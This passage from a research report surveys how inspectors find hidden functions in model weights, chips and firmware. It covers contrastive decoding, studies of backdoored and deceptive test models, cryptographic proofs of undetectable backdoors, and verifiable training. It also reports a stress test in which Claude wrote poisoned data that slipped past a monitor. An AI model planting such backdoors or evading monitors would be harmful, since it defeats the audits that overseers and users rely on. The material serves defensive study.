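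One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The words recovered from it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and amplifying the difference between the original and fine-tuned versions turned a requested joke about a barista and a physicist into one about "cozy cat coffee". Across 33 test models, an AI agent given this kind of information and allowed five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. An agent that could only chat with the two versions did so 39% of the time, even with 50 questions. The first agent recovered substantial detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

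In May 2026 Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail without reading activations at all. Their method, contrastive decoding, needs only the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible next token. It generates text one token at a time, giving each candidate x the score

log score(x) = (1 + β)·log p_fine-tuned(x) − β·log p_base(x)

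The constant β sets how strongly the method favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. With β = 1, the score is the fine-tuned probability squared, divided by the base probability. Suppose that after "The", the base and fine-tuned models both give "first" a probability of 0.1, while fine-tuning has raised "oven" from 0.001 to 0.05. The scores are 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1 for "first" and 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5 for "oven". The fine-tuned model alone would choose "oven" half as often as "first", but the combined method chooses it 25 times as often. To avoid nonsensical output, the method excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token.

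An inspector doesn't need to guess the subject of the fine-tuning. Brzozowski and colleagues dropped the chat format and had the model write from an empty prompt or from a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"), so that the fine-tuning had the greatest influence on what followed. They generated ten texts from each of these five openings, had a language model summarise all 50, and had another grade the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts from the training documents, such as a drug's name or an exact number.

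The tests covered 20 models and five sets of false facts on subjects such as baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. Contrastive decoding scored an average of at least 4 on 16 of the models. The activation comparison scored an average of 2.42 overall and usually revealed little more than the general subject. Contrastive decoding did better on 18 models, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. On the smaller models it took 17 seconds on average, compared with about 48 minutes for the activation comparison.

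The recovered texts also contained an expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to include. Claude Sonnet, which wrote the training documents, had repeatedly invented her, and she appeared in 25–56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. In the recovered texts she was a drug-approval official, a software executive and an archaeological chemist. Her presence could help an inspector recognise that the training data was synthetic, but it does not prove what the data contained. It also shows that the method recovers material unrelated to a hidden function.

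Contrastive decoding requires the full token probabilities from both models. Companies that sell access to a hosted model often provide probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or none at all, and a seller may never have released the earlier checkpoint. The method also works best for facts that fine-tuning has made generally more likely. A behaviour that depends on a rare situation may not appear in texts that begin with "The".

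Inspectors who lack an earlier checkpoint of a suspect model can compare it with an unrelated model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find features present in only one of two models with different architectures. The paper recommends this method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", with other tests to confirm any discovery.

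### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Many researchers suspect that these experiments overstate what an inspector could find in a real model. Minder and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. All the fine-tuning examples for a typical test model share a subject, so training can reduce the model's error by making it favour that subject even in unrelated text. When they added one unrelated text for every ten examples, the traces became much weaker. With one unrelated text per example, their agent could no longer reliably name the subject. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left few traces or none.

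Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection with 61 small models trained in seven ways to show one of three behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The most realistic training method altered part of the data that the original developer had used to teach the model which answers people prefer. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time in models trained this way, compared with an average of 41.1% across all seven methods.

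Behaviour copied from one model to another was also hard to find. When Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 clean models on the outputs of models that already had a behaviour, the oracle's accuracy fell to 16.3%. They suggest this is because the copies learn from answers written in a normal style, without the odd documents that make the behaviour easy to detect in the originals. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful information on any of the models, and Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that they helped with censorship either.

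Mixing in unrelated data hid behaviours less dependably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons, it made the oracle clearly less accurate in two, more accurate in two, and left its accuracy about the same in four. All these models had only about one billion parameters, and the behaviours were harmless, so larger models may differ. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes another collection of deceptive test models and concludes that they were too simple for the results to carry over to current systems.

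Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many test models have become less coherent and capable than any model a company would release. A commenter on the post thought "fried" was too strong, but agreed that the planted behaviours were more conspicuous than they should be for testing audits.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured the effect of such damage. They took 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained them with a method that preserved more of their general ability. The models that recovered the most ability also tended to become easier to read with one common tool that converts activations into words. Damaged test models can therefore make that tool look less effective than it is.

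The study's own 163 medical models gave mixed results. Each had a bias involving a patient's race, sex or age, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with a racial bias, activations revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among models with a bias about sex, activations revealed less in those that had kept more of their chat ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them.

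The censorship experiments provide some evidence against the objection, since text completion worked both there and in AuditBench. But having the model write the user's message, which was among the best tools in AuditBench, failed on the censored models.

How much the objection matters depends on how the behaviour got into the model. Taylor and colleagues note that a behaviour trained in deliberately may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident. An attacker who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on a narrow set of examples is doing much the same as the researchers, and would probably leave similar traces. But an attacker could also, with few resources, copy a behaviour through another model's outputs.

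## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners and audits may catch some of the backdoors that current ones miss, but theorists have constructed backdoors that no practical test can find without breaking the mathematics behind modern encryption. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the first formal proofs of this kind. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company can use a secret key to work out how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

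### What "undetectable" means

Let A be any test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model altered. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(altered model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) is negligible. The first probability is how often the test flags models from the dishonest training procedure, and the second is how often it flags models from the honest one. The difference shows how much the test's verdict depends on the backdoor. A test that ignores the model and flips a coin flags half of each kind, so its difference is 0. A scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 2% of clean ones has a difference of 0.88.

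The number n is a security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n, as 2⁻ⁿ does. For n = 128, 2⁻ⁿ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy.

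The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on A's access to the model. Both compare two ways of training a model rather than two files. When a company trains a model to order, the buyer can't check it by comparing hashes because no trusted copy of the clean weights exists.

### A backdoor that responds only to signed inputs

The black-box result uses digital signatures, like those that protect firmware updates. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but without the secret key nobody can efficiently produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

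The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. An ordinary loan application has almost no chance of containing a valid signature.

Suppose an efficient black-box tester could tell the two classifiers apart. They differ only on validly signed inputs, so the tester must have submitted one. But the tester doesn't have the secret key, so it would have had to forge a signature, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can do this efficiently. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. The construction works for any classifier.

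*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that an inspector who can read the weights can easily discover the signature check. The inspector still can't set off the backdoor. With an ordinary 64-bit trigger, reading the code reveals the value to enter, but this model contains only the public key. Seeing someone else use the backdoor doesn't help either, because each new message needs a new signature.

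Further training is also unlikely to remove the backdoor, because nobody without the key can produce an input that activates it. Safety training probably failed in the Sleeper Agents experiments for a similar reason.

### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result covers a narrower class of models, built on random Fourier features. Such a model first combines the input x with lists of random numbers gᵢ, and then learns only how much weight wᵢ to give each result:

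answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The shifts bᵢ are random too. A dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of almost every cosine, which reverses the answer.

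To detect the backdoor, a tester has to notice the regularity without knowing its direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way to do this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption standards on them. If they are right, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with both the weights and the training data.

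A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, assumes instead that nobody can efficiently find a large group of mutually connected points hidden among otherwise random connections. Its guarantee is weaker because, according to Eggen and colleagues, a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

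The random-features backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one because its key is the same for every input. Anyone who obtains an input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on other inputs.

A buyer could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers, or by having several parties generate them jointly, which works if at least one of them is honest. The company would also have to prove that it used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure. This is feasible in principle if the company only provides computing power, but much harder if the buyer is also paying for its expertise in designing the training.

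### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress the input, while the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The key holder can change any input substantially and still get almost the same output, which could produce false matches or hide real ones.

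Even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish these models from clean ones, because clean models contain such pairs of inputs too. Under standard assumptions about lattices, only the dishonest trainer can find them efficiently. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With hundredfold compression this is roughly 0.1, so a tester who is equally likely to receive a clean or an altered model would judge correctly about 55% of the time at best. That advantage is small but not negligible in the formal sense.

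The evidence is weaker for image classifiers in practical use. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two common designs, ResNet and Vision Transformer. Five defences, including Neural Cleanse, failed to neutralise the backdoors without making the models unusable, but Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims a proof for pre-trained classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise, not with the original. A buyer who expected ordinary weights might find the noise itself suspicious.

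For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues obtained a white-box result in 2024 using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and point out that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits. Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a language model's weights that an inspector with the weights can't efficiently trigger. According to Eggen and colleagues, this backdoor falls short of full white-box undetectability.

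### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
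3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the two functions could be interchangeable, and no one could tell which was the original.

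One defence is to train new models on random inputs labelled by the suspect model. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in 10,000 and each new model learns from 1,000 examples. Each training set then has only about a 10% chance of including an affected input (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), so most of the new models learn the original behaviour. The defender runs the suspicious input through all of them and rejects it if most of their outputs differ from the suspect model's.

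A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability up to about 1 − c·d·ε, or one half if that is larger. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the function class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, so richer classes are harder to defend.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing power is realistically limited, a class of functions is defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn them from examples. The class of all circuits of reasonable size is not defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide the altered answer so well that the defender does hardly better than guessing, even when given the circuit and the trigger.

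For some classes, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. A backdoor for a rare input needs many tests to single it out. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than one chance in a billion of needing 40 or more tests (1,000 ÷ 2⁴⁰), so the defender can reject any input that does. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for large neural networks.

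Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed, because the trigger in deceptive alignment is not random. The bad behaviour comes from the training itself, so a defence that trains new models might reproduce it. But developers would have the full training record, which the defender in the game does not.

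### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. The approach builds on an older method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60. The program calculates 17 + 60 = 77 and 25 − 60 = 65 (modulo 100), and then 77 + 65 = 42. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will almost certainly be right, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

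The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. For example, if they are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can calculate the answer for one input from the model's answers for others. The defender queries the model on random inputs that each look ordinary, so few of them are likely to activate a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for linear and polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs assume nothing about the model that the defender can't check, and the method doesn't need the model's weights.

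An earlier defence, from the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or can corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one while hardly reducing the model's overall accuracy. Querying inputs far from the chosen one avoids this problem.

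But the newer method relies on the correct response following one of these simple patterns, and nobody has shown that this holds for responses to photographs or questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorems show that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but not that the backdoors attackers plant in practice do. The gap is clearest for poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't create a trigger rule that is easy to plant but too hard for others to learn. If the attacker's model can learn the rule through training, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way.

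Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters were consistent with this. They tested two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the learnable kind, while both stayed at chance for the hard kind. The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and having the weights does not supply them. The theorem therefore helps someone who has already caught an attack more than an inspector who doesn't know whether there is one. It also doesn't cover a dishonest developer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

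Even where the white-box theorem of 2022 applies, the backdoor may give its owner little advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the key holder can fool a classifier with far smaller changes to inputs than attackers normally need. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper did not analyse what an attacker without the key could achieve, and that such an attacker can efficiently do better than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction avoids this weakness.

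The random-features backdoor is not difficult to build with ordinary numerical software, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) showed in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The altered model was 68.8% accurate, against 68.4% for a clean one, and in the best version the key reversed 99.9% of its answers. Six standard statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor. The same tests also found no difference between two clean models. This suggests that they rarely raise false alarms, but it doesn't show that they could detect a backdoor.

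These models took inputs of at most 128 numbers. The proof guarantees only that detection becomes hard as inputs get longer, so it doesn't establish whether 128 is enough. Collins and colleagues also did not try a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They add that the key holder has to make the same change to every input, so an owner who logs inputs might notice it recurring.

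## How the checks differ between networks, hardware and weights

No known method efficiently finds every backdoor in a set of weights, and none can exist if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Weights are otherwise the easiest of the three products to inspect. An inspector can copy the file at almost no cost, test it for as long as the budget allows, and know that every buyer whose file has the same hash received the same model.

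| | Hardware | Network equipment (firmware) | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trusted reference? | The layout or a known-good sample, if the inspector can get one | The source code, if the maker shares it | Usually only the publisher's own file |
| Does checking destroy the item? | Detailed inspection destroys a chip, but boards usually survive | No | No |
| Does one copy stand for all? | No | Yes, if the hashes match | Yes, if the hashes match |
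| Do the parts have a readable meaning? | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Does the item change after delivery? | Rarely | Often, through updates | A downloaded file does not, but a hosted model can |
| Can someone repair a fault? | Usually only by replacing the part | Yes, with a patch | Sometimes, but without certainty |

An attacker can alter one chip and leave the next untouched, so an inspector who takes one apart can draw conclusions about the others only by sampling. Comparing hashes shows in seconds whether two copies of a file are identical, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on inspecting one copy. If 10,000 buyers share the cost of a $1 million inspection, each pays $100, and the result applies to all their copies.

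Firmware shares this advantage, and it also has source code that a person can read. An instruction that compares a user name with a fixed word means the same thing to every programmer, and an inverter does the same job in every chip. The effect of a single weight of 0.37, however, depends on the other weights and on the input. A matching hash therefore links a router's binary to source code that an inspector can judge, while for a buyer's weights it shows only that they are identical to another copy.

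Each firmware update needs another inspection, as the British testers of Huawei's equipment found. Chips change much less, although many processors accept microcode updates, which alter how they carry out some instructions. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, but a customer who uses a model on the seller's servers has no file to hash, and the seller can replace the model at any time.

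Once someone finds a fault in firmware, the maker can send a patch to every device. The maker of a faulty chip can sometimes switch off the affected part through firmware, but otherwise the owner has to replace the chip. Weights are easy to replace but hard to repair, because further training may leave a backdoor in place. Developers who know when a fault was introduced can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training on different data, which is one reason to keep a good record of training.

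### Signed models

Publishers can sign a model's files the way manufacturers sign firmware updates. Buyers can then check that the files came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered them since.

The signature covers only those exact files. A firm that fine-tunes the model, or stores its weights at lower precision, produces a file with a different hash even if it has done nothing wrong. The firm then has to sign its own version and declare which model it started from, and customers have to trust that declaration.

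A signature also gives no evidence of how the publisher made the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes reporting a hash of the final model from proving that a particular training process took place. Only such a proof could tie weights to their training process the way binary equivalence ties firmware to its source code.

### Repeating a training run

For weights, the counterpart of binary equivalence would show that the final checkpoint came from the given training data, training program and random numbers. An inspector would retrain the model from these and compare the two checkpoints' hashes.

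An exact rerun of training would expose data the developer had not declared. It would also expose the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers in 2022, because the inspector would generate those numbers with the declared program and get different ones.

Ordinary training gives different weights on different processors. Computers round most of the numbers in training after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently. The resulting differences are tiny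 at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, settings and random seed (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). The three versions had similar accuracy, between 89.9% and 90.7%, but different weights.

To fix this, they calculated at higher precision than the model needed and rounded the result after each layer. Rounding removes most small differences, but if one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers still gives 2 and 3. So the trainer also records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice in borderline cases. With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights, both for the classifier (23 million parameters) and for a fine-tuned version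 of GPT-2, an early language model (117 million parameters).

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the rounding record was about 20 megabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes for 10,000 steps. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections from each step's record, but nobody could predict which ones. A dishonest trainer could also choose some of the roundings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives a trainer too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they want more research on the question.

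Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences between processors in *OPEN-1B* instead of recording them. Their software, from the company Gensyn, adds numbers in the same order on every processor. It treats extremely small numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so, and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the training data stays the same however many machines share the work.

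They used this software to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary PC or Mac and compare the result with the published hash, bit for bit. No one has come closer to a reproducible build for a language model of this size.

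Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, the model learned from a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. The slowdown would be far harder to accept for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

One ordinary computer can't replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The number of steps they need to check depends on how many the trainer altered. Suppose the trainer secretly added 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and spread them over 250 steps. Volunteers who together replayed 970 random steps would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one altered step. If the trainer had put all the documents into a single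 step, the volunteers would have to replay about 76,900 steps for the same chance, but poison concentrated like this might not work as well.

The volunteers all depend on Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, which the company describes as proprietary. A hidden function in that library would affect every replay in the same way, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler would affect everyone who used it.

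### Checking part of a run

Developers can also keep a record during training that lets an inspector check selected steps, but protecting the record against later changes is not enough. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that stores, for each step or chosen checkpoint, which documents the trainer used and a cryptographic commitment to the resulting weights. An auditor can verify that nobody has edited the ledger since, but not that the training happened as recorded, because a trainer could write false entries from the start.

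*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that combines a signed record with surprise replays. At every step, the system takes a compact fingerprint of the weights, and the fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next. It also repeats randomly chosen steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

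The replays work best against repeated cheating. If the system replays each step with a probability of 1%, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps has a 5% chance that none of them is replayed (0.99³⁰⁰), while one who falsifies a single step has a 99% chance. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program or extract its code. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the machine, and researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors.

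Some replay methods accept small differences between the recorded weights and the auditor's. A dishonest trainer can exploit this by making many changes that are each within the tolerance. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, therefore requires an exact match. It achieved an exact match only when the trainer and the auditor used matching environments, so an auditor may need the same type of hardware as the trainer.

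An auditor can also check a training record without replaying the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince someone else which data produced a set of weights. The paper's own procedure relies on the fact that a model fits text it has just seen unusually well, then gradually loses this advantage. An auditor who has the checkpoints and the declared data can measure how well each checkpoint predicts each portion of the text. If a checkpoint predicts the text it was supposedly just trained on no better than the other portions, the record is probably false.

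A trainer might instead invent a false history that leads to the right weights, for example by designing training examples that push the model toward them. To prevent this, the procedure derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example changes both, so the trainer can't design the examples around a known order.

In tests on a small GPT-2 model, the procedure detected faked checkpoints and the omission of even a small part of the declared data. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computing power as the training. But an auditor can't test for undeclared text. Secret additions change the weights by a suspicious amount only if they are large, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method is useful for checking whether a developer left out promised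 safety data, but much less useful for finding 250 poisoned documents.

Cryptographic proofs would avoid these gaps and could keep the data private. The trainer would publish a short proof that the declared calculation took place, and anyone could check it without repeating the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says training is much harder to prove than one use of a model, because it is far longer and each step depends on the last. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one system needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. Their own method took six seconds for a comparable step. At 22 minutes per step, proving the 80,957 steps of Open-1B would take more than three years, even if the model's much larger size added no time.

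### When a true record is not enough

An inspector who has verified every step of a training run knows exactly what text went into the model, but still has to work out whether any of it was harmful. Open-1B's 400 billion training tokens are roughly 300 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 2,300 years to read them, so developers use software to screen training data.

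Data that passes the screening can still alter a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which the language model Claude wrote training data intended to get past a monitor similar to those the company uses. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and made a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers had not intended. Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker might not be able to do, and Anthropic also uses other defences.

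Testing what a portion of the data does to a model is not always reliable either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data with little or no effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds similar clean data. In one experiment, a language model trained only on the suspect data never answered in German, the planted behaviour. With clean examples added to the training data, it answered 72% of prompts containing the trigger in German. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones. But an inspector who clears each supplier's data separately could miss a backdoor that appears only when the developer combines the datasets.

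A record may also leave out where the data came from. Developers now use other models to write, filter and grade training text, and those models have their own training histories. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced 1,060 such dependencies behind four well-documented model releases, in chains of up to eight links. Papers and code sometimes disagreed, and the developers hadn't known about some of the dependencies. This matters because a model can pass on a behaviour through text that looks normal. A complete record would have to cover every model in the chain, but many developers publish little about how they trained their models.

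Even a complete record of training covers only the weights. *HAMLOCK* (2025) showed with image classifiers that a hidden function split between a chip and a model can pass a check of the model alone. A buyer who doesn't trust the hardware therefore has to inspect both.

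## Working out who put a function there, and why

Finding a hidden function shows that it exists. People who accuse a supplier usually also claim that somebody built the function in deliberately, that a particular party did it, and that someone has used it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but people often treat proof that the function exists as proof of all three.

Showing that a hidden function exists is easier than showing who put it there or why, because anyone with the same chip, binary or weights can repeat the test. To judge whether a function is deliberate, investigators look for concealment, such as the misleading process name in the Zbtlink routers, and for an innocent purpose that would explain the function. Careless code can look just as suspicious, as it did in Huawei's products, and a deliberate function may only be an undocumented maintenance feature.

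Most evidence of who added a hidden function lies outside the product, in the source code history, the build server logs and the records of who held the signing key. The maker could have added it, but so could a supplier, an intruder or a disloyal employee. Even a complete history may identify only an account. Someone using the name Jia Tan planted the XZ Utils backdoor, but nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. Working hours, language and server locations can offer further clues, but an attacker can fake all of them.

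Proof of use comes from login records, recorded traffic or stolen data that turns up elsewhere. A lack of such evidence means little if using the function would leave no trace.

### The ESP32 commands

In March 2025 the Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced a backdoor in the ESP32, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip made by the Chinese company Espressif and used in millions of consumer devices. Its researchers had found 29 undocumented commands, which they presented at a security conference on 6 March, according to INCIBE's *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*. A post on the electronics forum Elektroda notes that the press release called the commands a backdoor but the researchers' slides did not. Security Affairs (2025) reported that Tarlogic then amended its announcement to say that "hidden feature" was a more appropriate term.

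A Bluetooth device has a host, which manages pairing and connections, and a controller, which runs the radio. The host sends the controller standard commands, and the Bluetooth standard reserves a range of codes for each manufacturer's own additions. Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases* explains that the firm found 29 commands in this range by reverse-engineering binaries that Espressif had published in its development kit. Nobody disputed that the commands existed. Some of them read or write the ESP32 chip's memory, one erases its flash storage, and another changes the address by which other Bluetooth devices recognise it.

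Whether this is a backdoor depends on who can send the commands. Jain (2025), replying for Espressif in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, wrote that nobody can send them by radio or over the internet unless the device has another flaw. In most products, the host and the controller run on the same ESP32 as parts of one program. Code that can send the commands there already has full control of the chip, so the commands give an attacker nothing new.

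In a less common arrangement, the ESP32 serves only as a Bluetooth radio for another computer, which sends it commands over a serial cable. According to Tarlogic, the hidden commands would then let an attacker who had taken over the computer extract Bluetooth pairing keys that the computer normally protects. The attacker could also write new code into the ESP32's working memory after Secure Boot had finished its checks, and make the chip act on special radio messages from then on. If the chip had no Secure Boot, or only the first version of it, the new code could survive a restart.

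Such a chip would contain a backdoor, but the attacker would have put it there. heise online's *Undocumented commands tear security hole in ESP32 Bluetooth* similarly argues that anyone able to misuse the commands already has enough access to do this sort of damage by other means. The press release went wrong by judging the commands by what they can do, without considering what an attacker must already control to use them.

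The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), classifies the commands as hidden functionality, which fits the facts better. Espressif clearly wrote them on purpose. Jain describes them as debugging aids of a kind common in Bluetooth controllers, and according to the Elektroda post, other manufacturers have similar commands for reading and writing memory. Later ESP32 series do not have the commands found in the ESP32. Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow Up Updates and Fixes Regarding ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* (2025) reports that the company has since released updates that disable the debugging commands, and has documented all the commands it added to the standard set.

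### Juniper's firewalls and the Dual_EC constant

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code created two backdoors, one of which let anyone with a fixed password log in as an administrator. The password looked like a template for a debugging message, a disguise that someone reading the code could easily miss and that is hard to explain innocently.

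The other backdoor let its owner decrypt VPN traffic, the encrypted traffic that companies send between their offices. It was a changed constant in Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as a standard in 2006. VPNs use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

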